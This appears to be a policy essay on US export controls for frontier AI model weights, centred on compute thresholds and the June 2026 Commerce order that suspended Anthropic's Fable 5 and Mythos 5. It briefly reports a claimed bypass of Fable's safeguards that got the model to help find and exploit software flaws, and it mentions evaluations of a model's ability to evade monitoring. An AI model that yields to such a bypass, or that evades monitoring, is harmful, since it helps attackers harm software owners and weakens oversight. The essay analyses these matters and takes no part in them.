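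Closed developers would have lost few sales under the rule, because it still let foreign customers send requests to models in American data centres, and a developer that sells access this way rarely needs to send its weights to a customer. The rule's limits on chip exports affected far more business.

Companies had 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), described the rule as the product of a broad interagency review and expected the concerns behind it to outlast the Biden administration. But two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim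 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

### Testing the threshold against the models of 2026

Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records. Had the rule survived, this entry on the list would have left Anthropic free to send the weights of most of that year's models anywhere.

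The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post called the news bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic has not given a figure for each model, so the rule might still have covered the two models that worried the government in June 2026.

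Even then, the threshold would have covered them only for a while, because the same performance takes less computation each year. Korinek and McKelvey used an estimate that implies efficiency triples annually. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the annual gain at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a model exactly at the threshold in January 2025.

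| Date | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| January 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| January 2027 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Two years later, training a model as capable as the ones BIS wanted to control in 2025 would therefore take between 3 and 11 percent of the threshold number of operations. Nesov made a similar calculation for Fable 5. If it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶.

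Training computation was a reasonable measure to choose in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that it was the most suitable one for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and regulators can measure it early and check it from outside. But the paper recommended it as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself, whereas the 2025 rule required a licence based on training computation alone.

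Kumar and Manning (2025) worried instead that a fixed threshold would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, which would give regulators a long list to supervise. Both problems can occur together, because a fixed threshold covers more models as the industry spends more and misses more models of any given ability as methods improve.

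Kaplan prefers to measure what finished models can do. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes testing a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and its share of the work in developing new systems, and placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories. These measures assess the danger more directly, but nobody can apply them fully until training ends, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. Computation is a cruder measure, but a regulator can check it in advance.

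### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected organisations. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

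Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters account that gives the second concern as the reason for the letter.

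The immediate cause was the government's belief that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable refuses many requests about hacking, but the government thought this method could get it to help with tasks such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to work on it again. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and access began to return the next day. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, but Lutnick's letter covers both models without conditions.

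### What Anthropic and the critics said

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the bypass amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of this. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such bypass.

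Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and outsiders have not seen the government's evidence. The argument about other models is still the right one to test. If GPT-5.5 found the same flaws as easily, withdrawing Fable did not protect anyone from that use, though it may have prevented other uses that the demonstration did not cover.

The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter did not meet this standard.

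Lawyers questioned whether Commerce had the power to send the letter. BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security wrote that private letters about chip sales to particular buyers were not new, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented and criticised its secrecy. It also reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

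Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global reports that he said no other department had needed to approve it. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about Fable's safeguards, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making policy through private letters when rules could apply to every company equally.

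Kessler pointed to a presidential order of 2 June that set up a voluntary scheme. Developers may show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which partners get early access. When another congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has other tools for limiting a model's spread. Although the scheme is legally voluntary, a developer that ignores it risks a letter like Anthropic's.

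### Weights, answers and chips

Control is easier when few companies can afford the high fixed cost of training a frontier model, because a regulator can deal with each of them. This advantage lasts only at the frontier, as falling training costs let more companies reach any fixed level of ability.

Once a regulator knows who has the weights, it still has to keep every copy from leaking. Suppose a developer keeps copies in 20 data centres, each with a 1 percent chance of a leak per year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent, in one year and 45 percent over three years. A licence can limit the number of places and set security standards for them, but it can't recall a leaked file. Smuggled chips are a smaller problem because chips are rival goods. Smuggling 1 percent of the controlled chips out of the country gives the buyers only 1 percent of the computing power, whereas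 one leaked copy of the weights gives its new owner the whole model.

Securing a model's weights does not stop rivals from training on its answers, which is called distillation. The 2025 rule did not address distillation, but the 2026 order briefly did, because nobody outside Anthropic could query the two models while they were off. The interruption also makes it less plausible that Moonshot drew heavily on Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, because Fable was on sale for only about 24 days of the six weeks Moonshot had. That was long enough to collect a useful set of answers, but it left less time to train on them.

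Anyone who has obtained weights still needs chips to run them, so a government can also restrict chips. Chips are physical objects from a few manufacturers, and the United States has restricted sales of its best ones to China since October 2022. Like high inference costs, chip controls deter commercial thieves far more than agencies with a few important tasks. The table shows how many chips the earlier examples of each would need, assuming that the whole serving cost of $4 per million tokens is spent on chips at $2 an hour.

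| Use | Tokens | Chip-hours | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency looking for flaws in an adversary's software | 10 billion in a month | 20,000 | About 28 for a month |
| A commercial service | 100 trillion in a year | 200 million | About 23,000 for a year |

A government could notice and perhaps block an order for 23,000 chips, but it has little hope of finding 28. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million NVIDIA H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them. A regulator that watched only those three developers would therefore miss most of the chips that could run stolen weights.

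A user can also rent chips in another country without moving anything across a border. The bill on remote access would let BIS regulate such rentals. Chip controls do almost nothing to restrict models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Commercial value fades faster than the power to do harm

A model loses most of its market within a year as rivals release better ones, but its capacity to do harm does not depend on what other models can do. If a set of weights could guide someone through an attack on a water utility in 2026, the same weights could still do so in 2028, when nobody would pay to use them. The danger may even grow, because the holder can train the weights further or run more copies as chips get cheaper.

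Defences also improve. Software makers fix the flaws that a model could find, often with the help of better models, so a stolen model of 2026 would face harder targets in 2028. The danger is therefore relative to the state of the world's defences rather than to the best model on sale, and the two change at different speeds. In the table, the first column uses the OpenRouter estimate of 3.2 log points a year, and the other two assume that defences remove half or a tenth of the remaining danger each year.

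| Years after release | Share of the market left | Danger left, fast defences | Danger left, slow defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 73% |

If a leaked model would do $100 million of harm in its first year, it would do $200 million in total with fast defences and $1 billion with slow ones. Web browsers that update themselves every few weeks are close to the fast case. Hospitals and factories that run old equipment are closer to the slow case, as is biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software patch.

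A developer's incentive to protect old weights therefore fades well before the danger does. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, so it will store a growing collection of files with little market value. If any of them is dangerous, the case for requiring security by law is strongest once the company no longer has a commercial reason to protect them.

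The same reasoning applies to setting a threshold. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which is convenient for a regulator. But the threshold would rise with the commercial frontier, releasing a model from control once larger ones appeared, even though its weights would be no less dangerous. A threshold meant to prevent harm should instead stay at a fixed level of ability and move only when defences have improved.

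Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, guarding an older closed one prevents very little, and the second exemption in the 2025 rule reflects this. If open models catch up as quickly as Nagle and Yue measured, controlling closed weights delays wider access by about three months, though matching a closed model on a science test does not prove that an open model can match it at hacking. The delay can still be valuable if the people who fix software use the time well. This is the best argument for giving Mythos 5 to the operators of critical infrastructure first, but it only weakly supports withholding the model from them, as the order did for its first two weeks.

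### What control costs

The most direct cost is lost sales. In the earlier example, a version earns $20 million a week and its revenue falls 5 percent each week. An 18-day ban at the end of its launch ramp would cost about $50 million, an eighth of its remaining revenue. Customers who moved to Anthropic's other models would have reduced the loss. Waiting 30 days for a government review would also reduce a model's starting market share by about a fifth if its rivals did not wait, because their appeal grows by about 0.23 log points in that time. A developer can avoid part of this loss by overlapping the review with its own final tests.

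Export controls can also reduce outside scrutiny. The British government's AI Security Institute was among the groups that tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Under the June order, it would have needed a licence to continue, as would foreign universities and security researchers. The order was issued because of faulty safeguards, yet for two weeks it also kept Anthropic's own foreign employees from working on the models.

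Licensing favours large developers because much of its cost is fixed. If lawyers, secure facilities and customer screening cost $10 million a year, that is 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue in just the third quarter of 2026, but a fifth of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $50 million annually. Private letters add to the disadvantage, since a small company can't read the rules that apply to its competitors and may not have anyone in Washington to ask. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical criteria, in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know which model abilities concern the government.

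Foreign customers may respond by choosing models that American officials cannot switch off. Suppose a Canadian insurer loses $50,000 a day when its model is unavailable and expects one 18-day ban every five years. Its expected loss is $180,000 a year, so it would pay up to that much extra each year to run an open model on its own machines. Keeping a second closed model ready is probably cheaper, but it helps less if that supplier is also American.

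Some of this demand would go to Chinese open models. The marketplace data can't show how much the order contributed to that shift, because American companies were already moving to those models before June and Kimi K3 came out within weeks of the ban. Anthropic's large share of spending on Vercel after Fable 5 returned suggests that most customers who wanted the model had waited. But they had lost access for less than three weeks. If a ban lasted longer than the three months open models take to catch up, customers would have much less reason to come back.
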